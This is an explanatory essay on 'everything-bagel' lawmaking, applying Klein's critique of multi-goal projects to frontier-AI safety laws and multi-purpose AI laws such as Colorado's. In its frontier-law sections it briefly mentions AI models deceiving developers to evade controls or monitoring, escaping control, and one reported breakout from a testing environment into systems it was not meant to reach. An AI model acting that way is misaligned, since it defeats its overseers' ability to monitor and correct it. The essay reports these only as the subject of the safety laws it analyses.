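# Everything-Bagel Lawmaking and Multi-Purpose AI Bills

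## What is the everything-bagel complaint?

"Everything-bagel liberalism" is the habit of loading a public project with so many worthy goals that it becomes slow, expensive or impossible to finish. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, coined the phrase in an essay of April 2, 2023. The complaint is that adding goals to a project can defeat its main purpose, and it applies as readily to statutes, including bills on artificial intelligence, as to buildings. Some AI bills deal only with disasters that the most powerful systems might cause. Others also address bias, working conditions, privacy and children's safety. A legislator choosing between the two kinds would want to know whether the added goals will keep the bill from passing or weaken the resulting law. Klein wrote about an apartment building and a subsidy program rather than AI bills, but the complaint's strengths and gaps are easiest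 to see in those cases.

### Tahanan

*The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (Klein, 2023) starts with Tahanan, a San Francisco building of 145 studio apartments for chronically homeless people, with social workers on site. It took three years to build and cost less than $400,000 a unit. Affordable housing in the Bay Area routinely takes twice as long and costs almost twice as much.

Klein says the builders had two advantages. A 2017 state law let them skip the city's discretionary review, so planning approval took four months. A $50 million grant from Charles and Helen Schwab, given on condition that they finish in under three years and for under $400,000 a unit, let them start without city money and the rules attached to it. One of those rules, an ordinance known as 14B, favors contractors with average revenue below $7 million a year. San Francisco has few capable small contractors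 available, so the same few end up attached to many jobs at once. Rebecca Foster heads the Housing Accelerator Fund, which led the development. Her team estimates that rules of this sort could delay a building as large as Tahanan by six to nine months and add millions of dollars to its price. City-funded projects must also follow local hiring rules, buy power from the city's own utility, and pass a design review by the Arts Commission and a disability review by the mayor's office, although the buildings already comply with federal disability law. Foster described reviewers arriving at the end and finding every door threshold two centimeters off. That can keep residents out for another couple of months and, if the project then misses a financing deadline, cost another $2 million.

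Hardly anyone would vote against disability access or small contractors taken singly, which is why such lists grow.

Researchers at the Urban Institute and the California Housing Partnership had already checked the building's figures. In *Evaluation of the Homes for the Homeless Fund*, Rinzler, Alvarez-Nissen and colleagues (2022) found that it took three years and one month and cost $377,000 a unit, excluding land. That was 41 percent below the $642,000 median for 25 comparable San Francisco projects, but much of the difference comes from the size of the rooms. Compared with seven projects made up only of studios or single rooms, the gap shrinks to 34 percent, and per square foot Tahanan cost about as much as those seven and more than the full group. The people who built it named the small apartments (260 square feet each) and tight floor plans as the main source of the savings. This doesn't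 refute Klein's argument, because they also said that private money and the fast-track law allowed them to stick to that design. Neither factory-built units nor the fast-track law explains the savings by itself, since four projects with factory-built units and seven that used the law cost roughly as much as the others.

The project still used public money. Public funds repaid the private ones after completion, and the city makes an annual lease payment that covers the debt on a 30-year loan. Using private money first changed which rules applied during construction.

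So Tahanan is decent evidence that a team working outside the usual process, with a fixed budget and deadline, can build homes for far less, but it is weak evidence about what any particular rule costs. The figure for 14B is a developer's estimate. Tipping Point, the charity that financed the building, also commissioned the evaluation, and staff of the California Housing Partnership had worked on the building's financing. The evidence for lower costs is somewhat stronger because the same builders later met their targets at a second site on Valencia Street, again with up-front money and prefabricated parts, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *An S.F. affordable housing project cost half as much as usual*.

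### The conditions on chip subsidies

Klein's other case is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provides $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States. An industry association estimates that building and running such a factory over ten years costs about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. In February 2023 the Commerce Department set out its terms for the money in *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), a document from its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the program. A company seeking more than $150 million in direct funding had to submit a plan for its workers' access to child care. Every applicant had to write an equity strategy for bringing economically disadvantaged people into its workforce, and a construction plan that covered efforts to include women. The department "strongly encourages"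 project labor agreements, which fix wages and work rules with unions for a construction job, and an applicant without one had to show other measures to prevent delays. Klein lists further pages on minority-, veteran- and women-owned suppliers, a climate plan, and community investment in areas such as transit, housing and schools.

Part of this list came from Congress. The statute makes a company ineligible unless it commits to worker and community investment, including programs for disadvantaged people, and secures training commitments from regional colleges. The child care plan is not one of those conditions and appears to be the department's own addition. One of the burdens Klein lists, an environmental questionnaire, is a weaker example than he suggests. It was part of a preliminary stage that applicants could skip, and the department offered it as a way to start environmental review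 earlier.

Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, told Klein that the conditions were nudges that served the main goal. She argued that a new factory needs 7,000 to 9,000 workers and unemployment in the building trades is close to zero, so recruiting women, and therefore providing child care, is part of getting it built. Klein accepts this reasoning for the training partnerships but doubts it for supplier diversity and community investment. Apart from the subsidy itself, he found no sustained effort in the terms to lower costs, for instance through faster environmental review or easier visas for skilled workers. Raimondo answered that both would take an act of Congress.

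### Three claims in one metaphor

The complaint contains three separate claims, and a person can hold one of them without the others.

The plainest version of the complaint is that each added goal has a cost. Few people in the debate deny this outright, but they disagree about how large the cost is and who would bear it if the goal were left out. Klein's own worry is that many small requirements, none of them decisive, add up in an industry where the United States is already behind on price. He does not predict that the chip program will fail because of its child care requirement, since companies that build such expensive factories can manage that.

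Klein also claims, based on his reading of bills and guidelines, that officials add goals and seldom remove any. The history of 14B fits this claim. San Francisco adopted the ordinance in 1984 as a preference for minority- and female-owned contractors. After California banned such preferences in 1996, the city rewrote the ordinance around small businesses instead of repealing it. A proper test would compare the number of requirements repealed with the number added over some period, but Klein offers no such count.

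The last claim is that officials deny the trade-offs exist. Klein's example is Raimondo. When he objected that many of the conditions seemed likely to raise costs, she answered that cheaper chips would come from innovation, and pointed to $11 billion for research and development. She does not concede in any of the answers he quotes that a condition might add to the price. This complaint would not apply to an official who said openly that union labor will raise the price by some percentage and is worth it, even if that official was wrong about the price.

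Klein himself limits the complaint. He writes that adding goals is sometimes "exactly the right thing to do", and gives domestic supply chains for renewable energy and good jobs in chip factories as examples of worthwhile goals. He gives no rule for telling these cases from the others. Matthew Yglesias, who had criticized the same industrial policy a few weeks earlier, tried to draw the line more exactly in *Every policy objective, all the time, all at once*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He wrote that nobody wants every policy to pursue one goal single-mindedly. A few related goals can sit together even when they conflict, as in national parks, which protect wildlife and also need parking lots for visitors. Sometimes a bill needs a logroll, a bargain in which each group votes for the bill in exchange for something it wants, and he thought it counterproductive for policy purists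 to spend much time angry about that. He objected to self-deception. He thought the best reading of the child care condition was that it was empty wording that let advocates claim a win, and the worst was that officials had convinced themselves it cost nothing.

He added that timing matters, which the metaphor leaves out. In a deep recession, even a wasteful project does some good by employing idle workers. At full employment, workers assigned to one requirement are taken away from other work. An extra goal therefore displaces more when the people and money it needs are scarce.

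Other readers took the trade-off claim much further than either man. A post at Econlib, a libertarian economics site, concluded that the housing problem would already be solved if government weren't blocking the solutions. Klein draws the opposite lesson. He wants government to become able to house everyone, because there is not enough private money to do it. People can thus use the same complaint to argue for trimming a public program or abolishing it, depending on what they already thought of public programs.

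### Dayen's reply: conditions build the coalition

The fullest early answer to the complaint came from the left. Dayen (2023), executive editor of the liberal magazine The American Prospect, called there for "a liberalism that builds power". He argued that conditions on public money create the political support a long program needs, because unions, neighbors and local officials who get something from a factory will defend it when a later government wants to cut the funds.

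Dayen reasoned that if conditions scared firms off, few would apply, but the chip program drew 200 statements of interest in its first two months. Companies also announced $216 billion in manufacturing investment between August 2022 and early May 2023. Good labor practices add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of renewable-energy projects. At Blue Bird, a maker of electric school buses in rural Georgia, 1,400 workers won a union election after a federal grant condition kept the company from paying for outside anti-union campaigns. Dayen's counterexample is Tesla, which received a $465 million federal loan without labor conditions, came to dominate the electric car market, and fought unions throughout. In his view, this dragged down standards at its competitors too.

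These facts prove less than Dayen wants. The investment followed very large subsidies, and nobody knows how much more or less would have come without the conditions. A statement of interest required only a brief description of a planned application, so 200 of them are better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to comply. Blue Bird shows that a labor condition can achieve its labor purpose, which Klein never denied. Tesla arguably supports Klein's case, because the loan was meant to start an electric car industry and Dayen himself says it did. The labor cost figure is the most useful evidence because it shows that one of the added requirements costs little, though it covers only labor practices in one kind of project. Dayen also reports that the approach he defends failed with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which resisted the government's guidance on labor at its Arizona factory and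 brought in non-union workers from out of state. He explains that a few chip firms can walk away from a deal, and that Congress had declined to write union neutrality into the law.

Klein responded that July in a column reprinted as The New York Times' *I want a 'liberalism that builds.' What's wrong with that?* (2023). He wrote that Dayen looks only at how a coalition gains power, and that failed projects weaken it, especially the unions and agencies that voters blame. He also asked who is in the coalition when its members disagree. Factory-built housing, for example, is good for the unions in the factory but bad for the construction unions that would have done the work on site. His preferred example was the collapsed section of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, which Pennsylvania rebuilt within weeks, using union labor, after the governor suspended the ordinary procedures. Robert Kuttner,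 Dayen's colleague, cited the same bridge as evidence that unions can strongly support cutting red tape once they have a part in the work. He called Klein half right and blamed much of the delay on corporations that use procedure to slow things down.

The bridge supports both of them, though it is only one emergency repair. The governor kept one added goal and dropped many others, which is roughly the selective approach Yglesias had described.

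### The housing advocates' defense

Another reply is that removing a rule can shift costs elsewhere. In *Poppy Seed Bagel Progressivism*, Silverstein (2025) applies this argument to rules that make builders pay the locally prevailing wage. The median construction laborer earned $22.47 an hour in May 2024, enough to rent a modest two-bedroom apartment in 14 states. A laborer at the 25th percentile earned $18.32, which was not enough in any state. Cutting wages to build cheaper homes could therefore leave more people needing them. Silverstein, who heads the Poverty & Race Research Action Council, makes a similar argument about insulation, which lowers later utility bills. He also points out that three-bedroom apartments look expensive per unit but much less so per occupant. This matters for Tahanan because its savings are largest per unit, the measure that favors small studios.

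Silverstein shows that the wage floor matters to workers, but he does not estimate how far pay would fall without it, or whether the public would lose more elsewhere than it saved on construction. He agrees that current programs carry too many requirements, and the poppy seed bagel in his title stands for a program with fewer of them. Ishimatsu (2025), in *The Promise of "Everything Bagel Liberalism"*, is less willing to give anything up. He argues that a coalition that looks out for everybody makes something better than the sum of its parts, and that housing designed for cost alone will be poor housing. His case rests on values, and he presents no data.

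Klein and Silverstein disagree less about labor than their dispute over everything-bagel lawmaking suggests. By 2025 Klein had made his complaint part of a wider program called abundance, which he explained in 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted* through the question of what we need more of and how we get it. He described unions in California using environmental review to threaten developers with delay until they made concessions on labor, and said he would rather protect workers directly through labor law. Silverstein would also prefer general labor law, with higher minimum wages and stronger bargaining rights for everyone, but he would relax the wage rules in housing programs only after those protections exist. They still disagree about the order of these changes, which matters because anyone who removes a goal from a project on the grounds that a separate law should deal with it is relying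 on that law to pass.

### From buildings to AI bills

Applying the complaint to AI legislation requires defining two terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislatures often define it by the amount of computation used to train it, commonly with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. In laws about such models, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and a common threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

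The developer of an AI system builds it, and the deployer uses it on customers, workers or citizens. If a software company sells a hospital a program that ranks job applicants, and the hospital uses it to hire, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful unequal treatment or effects that result from using an automated system, such as when that program ranks applicants lower because of their race. Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Congress can override all state rules on a subject, or it can set a floor that leaves stricter state laws in place.

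People use "broad" for three different things: how many purposes a law has, how many firms it covers, and how many separate duties it imposes. A law can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in another. A law requiring every employer to tell applicants when software has ranked them would have one purpose and one duty, but it would cover a very large number of firms. Another law might require only the five largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report accidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for audits, all to prevent catastrophes. It would have one purpose and cover very few firms, but impose several duties on each. A third law might have chapters on children's chatbots, workplace monitoring and imitated voices. It would have several purposes, but many of the firms it covers would fall under only one chapter.

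Tahanan's builders avoided many duties that would all have applied to the same project. A bill with many purposes creates a similar burden only if its duties apply to the same firm. If they apply to different firms, the bill's many purposes might still lose it votes, but apartment prices in San Francisco can't be used to estimate that loss.

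## What do narrow frontier-risk laws require?

A narrow frontier law deals with catastrophic risk and applies to developers of frontier models. California enacted the first such state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted much of its wording, and a bill in Congress builds on it. All of these put several duties on a small number of very large companies.

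### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute's text in a public database of AI laws. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The company must itself have used that much computing power or intend to, so the law doesn't cover a startup that makes modest changes to another firm's model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", and must meet stricter requirements, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In its findings, the Legislature explains that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may one day be dangerous enough to need another law.

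SB 53 uses the common thresholds for catastrophic risk, which are harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. It counts serious injuries as well as deaths, doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, and requires all the harm to come from a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

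These conditions exclude more than the high numerical thresholds alone would. If a chatbot harmed sixty people in separate conversations, the harm would not qualify because there would be no single incident. If human hackers directed a model through a billion-dollar cyberattack, that would probably not qualify either, because the law covers only cyberattacks in which the model acts without meaningful oversight. This gap is strange, since the law's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted it.

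A large developer's main duty is to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model). The company must also explain how it handles the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

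The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. It requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but that framework can be lax. The company can also loosen it later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to the findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly turns promises into obligations, which also gives them a reason to promise less.

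Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official has to approve the report, and the law gives the state no power to delay a release because of the report's contents.

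Large developers also report on models they haven't released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering one to report it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

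- someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

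All of these except deception require actual harm. If someone stole a company's model weights, the company would not have to report the theft under this law until someone was hurt.

SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by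 clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under this section if it doesn't.

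### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, the developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from causing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model.

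SB 53 contains none of these duties. It reduces the duty of care to a statement of intent that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Incident reports are due within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in SB 1047. SB 53's fines are also smaller. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, a maximum above $10 million for any model over the $100 million threshold. The maximum would have tripled for repeat violations.

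SB 1047 and SB 53 both focused mainly on catastrophic risk, but SB 1047 could have made it unlawful to release a model, while SB 53 mostly requires a company to disclose its plans and follow them. The number of purposes a bill has is therefore a poor guide to how much it requires of a company.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out further from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in her memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026). The changes replaced much of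 the text with language from SB 53 and removed a requirement that a model's computing costs exceed $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The remaining differences are mainly in reporting. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident and must file disclosures with the state, and an office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

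Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely tracks the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states.

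The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the state Senate passed before final enactment, sets out how the audit would work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

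Such an audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, a failure that outsiders would otherwise struggle to detect. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with a lax one could still pass.

The engrossed bill also sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and requires large developers to register, disclose their major owners and pay fees that cover the cost of administering the act. Fines under the signed law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Wilson Sonsini reports that most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and those on frameworks and audits a year later.

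The federal bill would go further. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, after separating it from a larger draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model must provide transparency and incident reports. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months must also publish a framework, undergo an annual audit and register. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization." Because the bill counts development spending, it covers heavily funded companies that sell little, which California's revenue test could miss.

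The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditor need not do, and would report at least every six months. The bill defines adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This avoids the impossible demand that a model carry no risk. But verifiers would have to weigh likely commercial and medical benefits against a small chance of an enormous loss, with little past experience to help them estimate that chance. A model could pass despite being quite dangerous if it were useful enough. A new under secretary of commerce would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks by regulation.

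The FRONTIER Act covers some dangers that SB 53 leaves out. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons, and it treats a loss of control or a theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. If that amounts to a loss of control, the bill would require a report within 72 hours. SB 53 would require one only if the breakout had caused serious enough harm or involved the kind of deception the law describes.

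The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a power that none of the three state laws contains. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 90 days after finding in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and could renew the order only after making a new finding. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last 45 days. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

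Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees in July, with no further action by early September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also soften the clause preempting state laws. Trahan released an outline on November 19 but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

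The table compares the three state laws with the federal bill as introduced. All four use the threshold of 10^26 operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across 36 months; top tier over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
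| Safety framework | Company chooses thresholds and safeguards | Same as California | Same as California | Regulations set minimum requirements |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (engrossed bill) | 72 hours |
| Required outside checks | None | None | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit; top tier also needs a licensed verifier |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for violating an emergency order |
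| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Mostly starts January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | Pending in the House |

### Goals other than preventing catastrophe

These laws also contain provisions less obviously linked to catastrophe. One test of whether such a provision serves a separate goal is whether anyone would still want it if frontier models posed no catastrophic risk.

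By this test, CalCompute is a separate goal. SB 53 sets up a consortium to design this public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and SB 1047 had included the same project. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as infrastructure for startups and researchers, who would want cheap computing power regardless of how safe frontier models were. The cluster could also support safety research, because academics who want to study the dangers of large models often can't afford to run them, and the California Legislature (2025) describes the platform's purpose as expanding "safe and equitable AI research". But the statute reserves no capacity for safety work and leaves the consortium to recommend who should get access.

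CalCompute was in SB 53 before most of the safety duties, so it was not an extra attached to a finished safety law. In early 2025, Wiener's bill consisted of the computing project and the whistleblower protections. Assembly amendments later added the transparency act.

Klein's complaint could apply directly to CalCompute if California builds the cluster. The consortium must plan for AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. Three of its 14 members represent labor organizations, and another three represent stakeholder groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Its report must cover equitable routes into the technology workforce and ways to prioritize existing public employees. These requirements could slow CalCompute, but they place no duty on AI developers. The CalCompute section takes effect only if the Legislature appropriates money for it, while the safety duties apply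 either way.

The whistleblower chapter mainly serves the catastrophic-risk aim, although it sits in California's Labor Code. It adds protection only for employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only for disclosures about catastrophic danger or violations of the act, whereas a law meant to improve working conditions at AI companies would protect staff in general. The chapter also helps enforce the act's other duties. The state receives a company's own summary of risks from internal use, and an employee may be the only person able to say that the summary is misleading.

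The FRONTIER Act leaves out whistleblower protection. Its sponsors took it from a larger draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation. None of the nine sections in Trahan's summary of the July bill offers that protection. Audits and licensed verifiers make up for part of the loss, but trimming a bill by removing whatever looks like a labor provision may also remove some of its safety provisions.

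Some small items in SB 53's core duties also have little to do with catastrophe. For example, developers must list the languages a model supports and give the public a way to contact them, but this information is almost useless for judging whether the model could help build a weapon. These items fit the broader aims in the bill's findings, which mention consumer protection, competition and public trust. Developers already have the information these items require.

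Utah's HB 286 had a more substantial second purpose, which was child protection. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, proposed a public safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

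Parents would want protection from harmful chatbots even if no model could cause mass casualties, so the child protection plan serves a separate goal. Unlike CalCompute, it adds work for the same companies that must write the public safety plan, so it is more like the stacked requirements on San Francisco housing. The overlap has some advantages, since a developer already preparing one public plan can use the same staff and procedures for another.

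However, the coverage rule is a poor fit for the second purpose, child safety. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a rough way to find models that might help make a biological weapon, and a worse way to find chatbots that could harm a child, because a company can build a popular companion app on a much smaller model. HB 286 would have missed such an app while covering a large developer's general assistant. A separate child-safety law could have based its threshold on the number of young users instead of computing power.

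HB 286 failed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the state Senate after White House opposition, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

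## What do multi-purpose AI laws require?

Utah's HB 286 added one extra purpose to a frontier law, whereas multi-purpose AI laws have several aims from the start. Lawmakers have written them in two ways. A general-duty law applies one set of duties to AI used in many sectors, so a bank and a hospital must follow the same rules. A package law has separate chapters, each with its own subject, duties and covered firms, so the bank and the hospital may have to follow different chapters. Colorado passed a general-duty law in 2024, and Connecticut passed a package law in 2026. The two laws require very different things of the same business, though commentators have called both broad.

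### Colorado's general duty

The Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as SB 24-205, gave companies a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Colorado has since replaced it with a less demanding law, but the 2024 text shows the design in its stricter form.

The act's main duties concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, at what price or on what terms a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

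"Substantial factor" was a loose test, which an AI output met if it assisted in the decision and could change the result, whether or not it did. The act also listed technologies, such as spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, that were not high-risk unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. This part of the list exempted nothing, because a spreadsheet that did neither was already not high-risk.

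Suppose the hospital in the earlier hiring example is in Colorado, and the ranking program it bought from a software company favors people with unbroken work histories. The program might rank many women lower because they took time off to raise children.

As the developer, the software company had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination that it knew about or could reasonably foresee. It had to give the hospital a description of the program's expected uses, known misuses, and limitations, a summary of the kinds of training data, an account of its bias testing, and instructions for human monitoring. Its website had to list the high-risk systems it sold and explain how it managed the risk of discrimination. If its own testing showed that the program had probably discriminated against applicants, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the company had 90 days to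 inform the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

The hospital, as the deployer, had more duties. It also owed reasonable care, and it needed a risk-management program that named the people and procedures it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The program had to be reasonable given the hospital's size and published standards such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The hospital also had to complete an impact assessment of the ranking software, then repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the software's purpose, data and performance, the risks of discrimination, and the steps taken against them. Someone at the hospital should have noticed the problem with career breaks during this assessment.

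The hospital also had duties to each applicant. Before deciding, it had to tell her that it was using the software and for what purpose. If it rejected her, it had to give the main reasons, explain how far the software had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. She could correct wrong information and appeal, and a person had to review the appeal if technically feasible. The hospital also had to summarize its high-risk systems on its website and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

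The act gave companies a way to show "reasonable care." If the attorney general sued a company that had met the documentation and notice requirements, the court had to presume that the company had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. This made the duty more predictable, but it also rewarded paperwork. A hospital with a complete file on a biased program would have been in a better position in court than one with a fair program and no file. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, but the applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where the presumption didn't apply.

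These duties would have applied to a great many businesses. An article in the National Law Review warned employers that they would "almost certainly be deployers", particularly in hiring. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the website summary if it used the software as intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed on any suitable assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals.

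The act tried to limit duplication. One risk-management program could cover several AI systems, and a company could reuse an impact assessment prepared for another law if it was similar enough. Insurers that followed Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms complied automatically, as did banks under equivalent supervision. San Francisco's housing rules had no such provision, so the city required an extra disability review.

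Discrimination is the only harm SB 24-205 names, but the act had about three aims: preventing discrimination, disclosing the use of AI, and giving people a way to fix mistakes. As with CalCompute, the test is whether anyone would still want the other provisions if no hiring program ever discriminated. An applicant would still want to correct an error if the software had confused her record with someone else's. People might also want to know when they are talking to a machine, and a separate section required companies to tell them unless it was obvious. Most of the act's breadth came from the number of sectors and firms it covered, so counting its aims understates how broad it was.

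### The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule

Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation* (2024) likens Colorado's approach to the European Union's AI Act because both laws adjust their duties to the level of risk. The comparison fits only one part of the European law, which also contains bans, transparency requirements and separate rules for general-purpose models.

The bans cover a short list of practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or students for anything other than medical or safety reasons. Companies can't make these practices legal by completing an assessment or giving notice.

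The part on high-risk systems is the closest to Colorado's act. It covers uses such as hiring, schooling, credit, policing and border control, along with AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. If the software company sold its ranking program to a hospital in France, it would have to manage the program's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design the program so that people can oversee it. Before the sale, it would also have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the program meets the law's requirements, which Colorado's act did not require. For hiring software, the company does this assessment itself. The French hospital would have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the program, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. A public hospital would also have to assess the program's effect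 on fundamental rights. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties.

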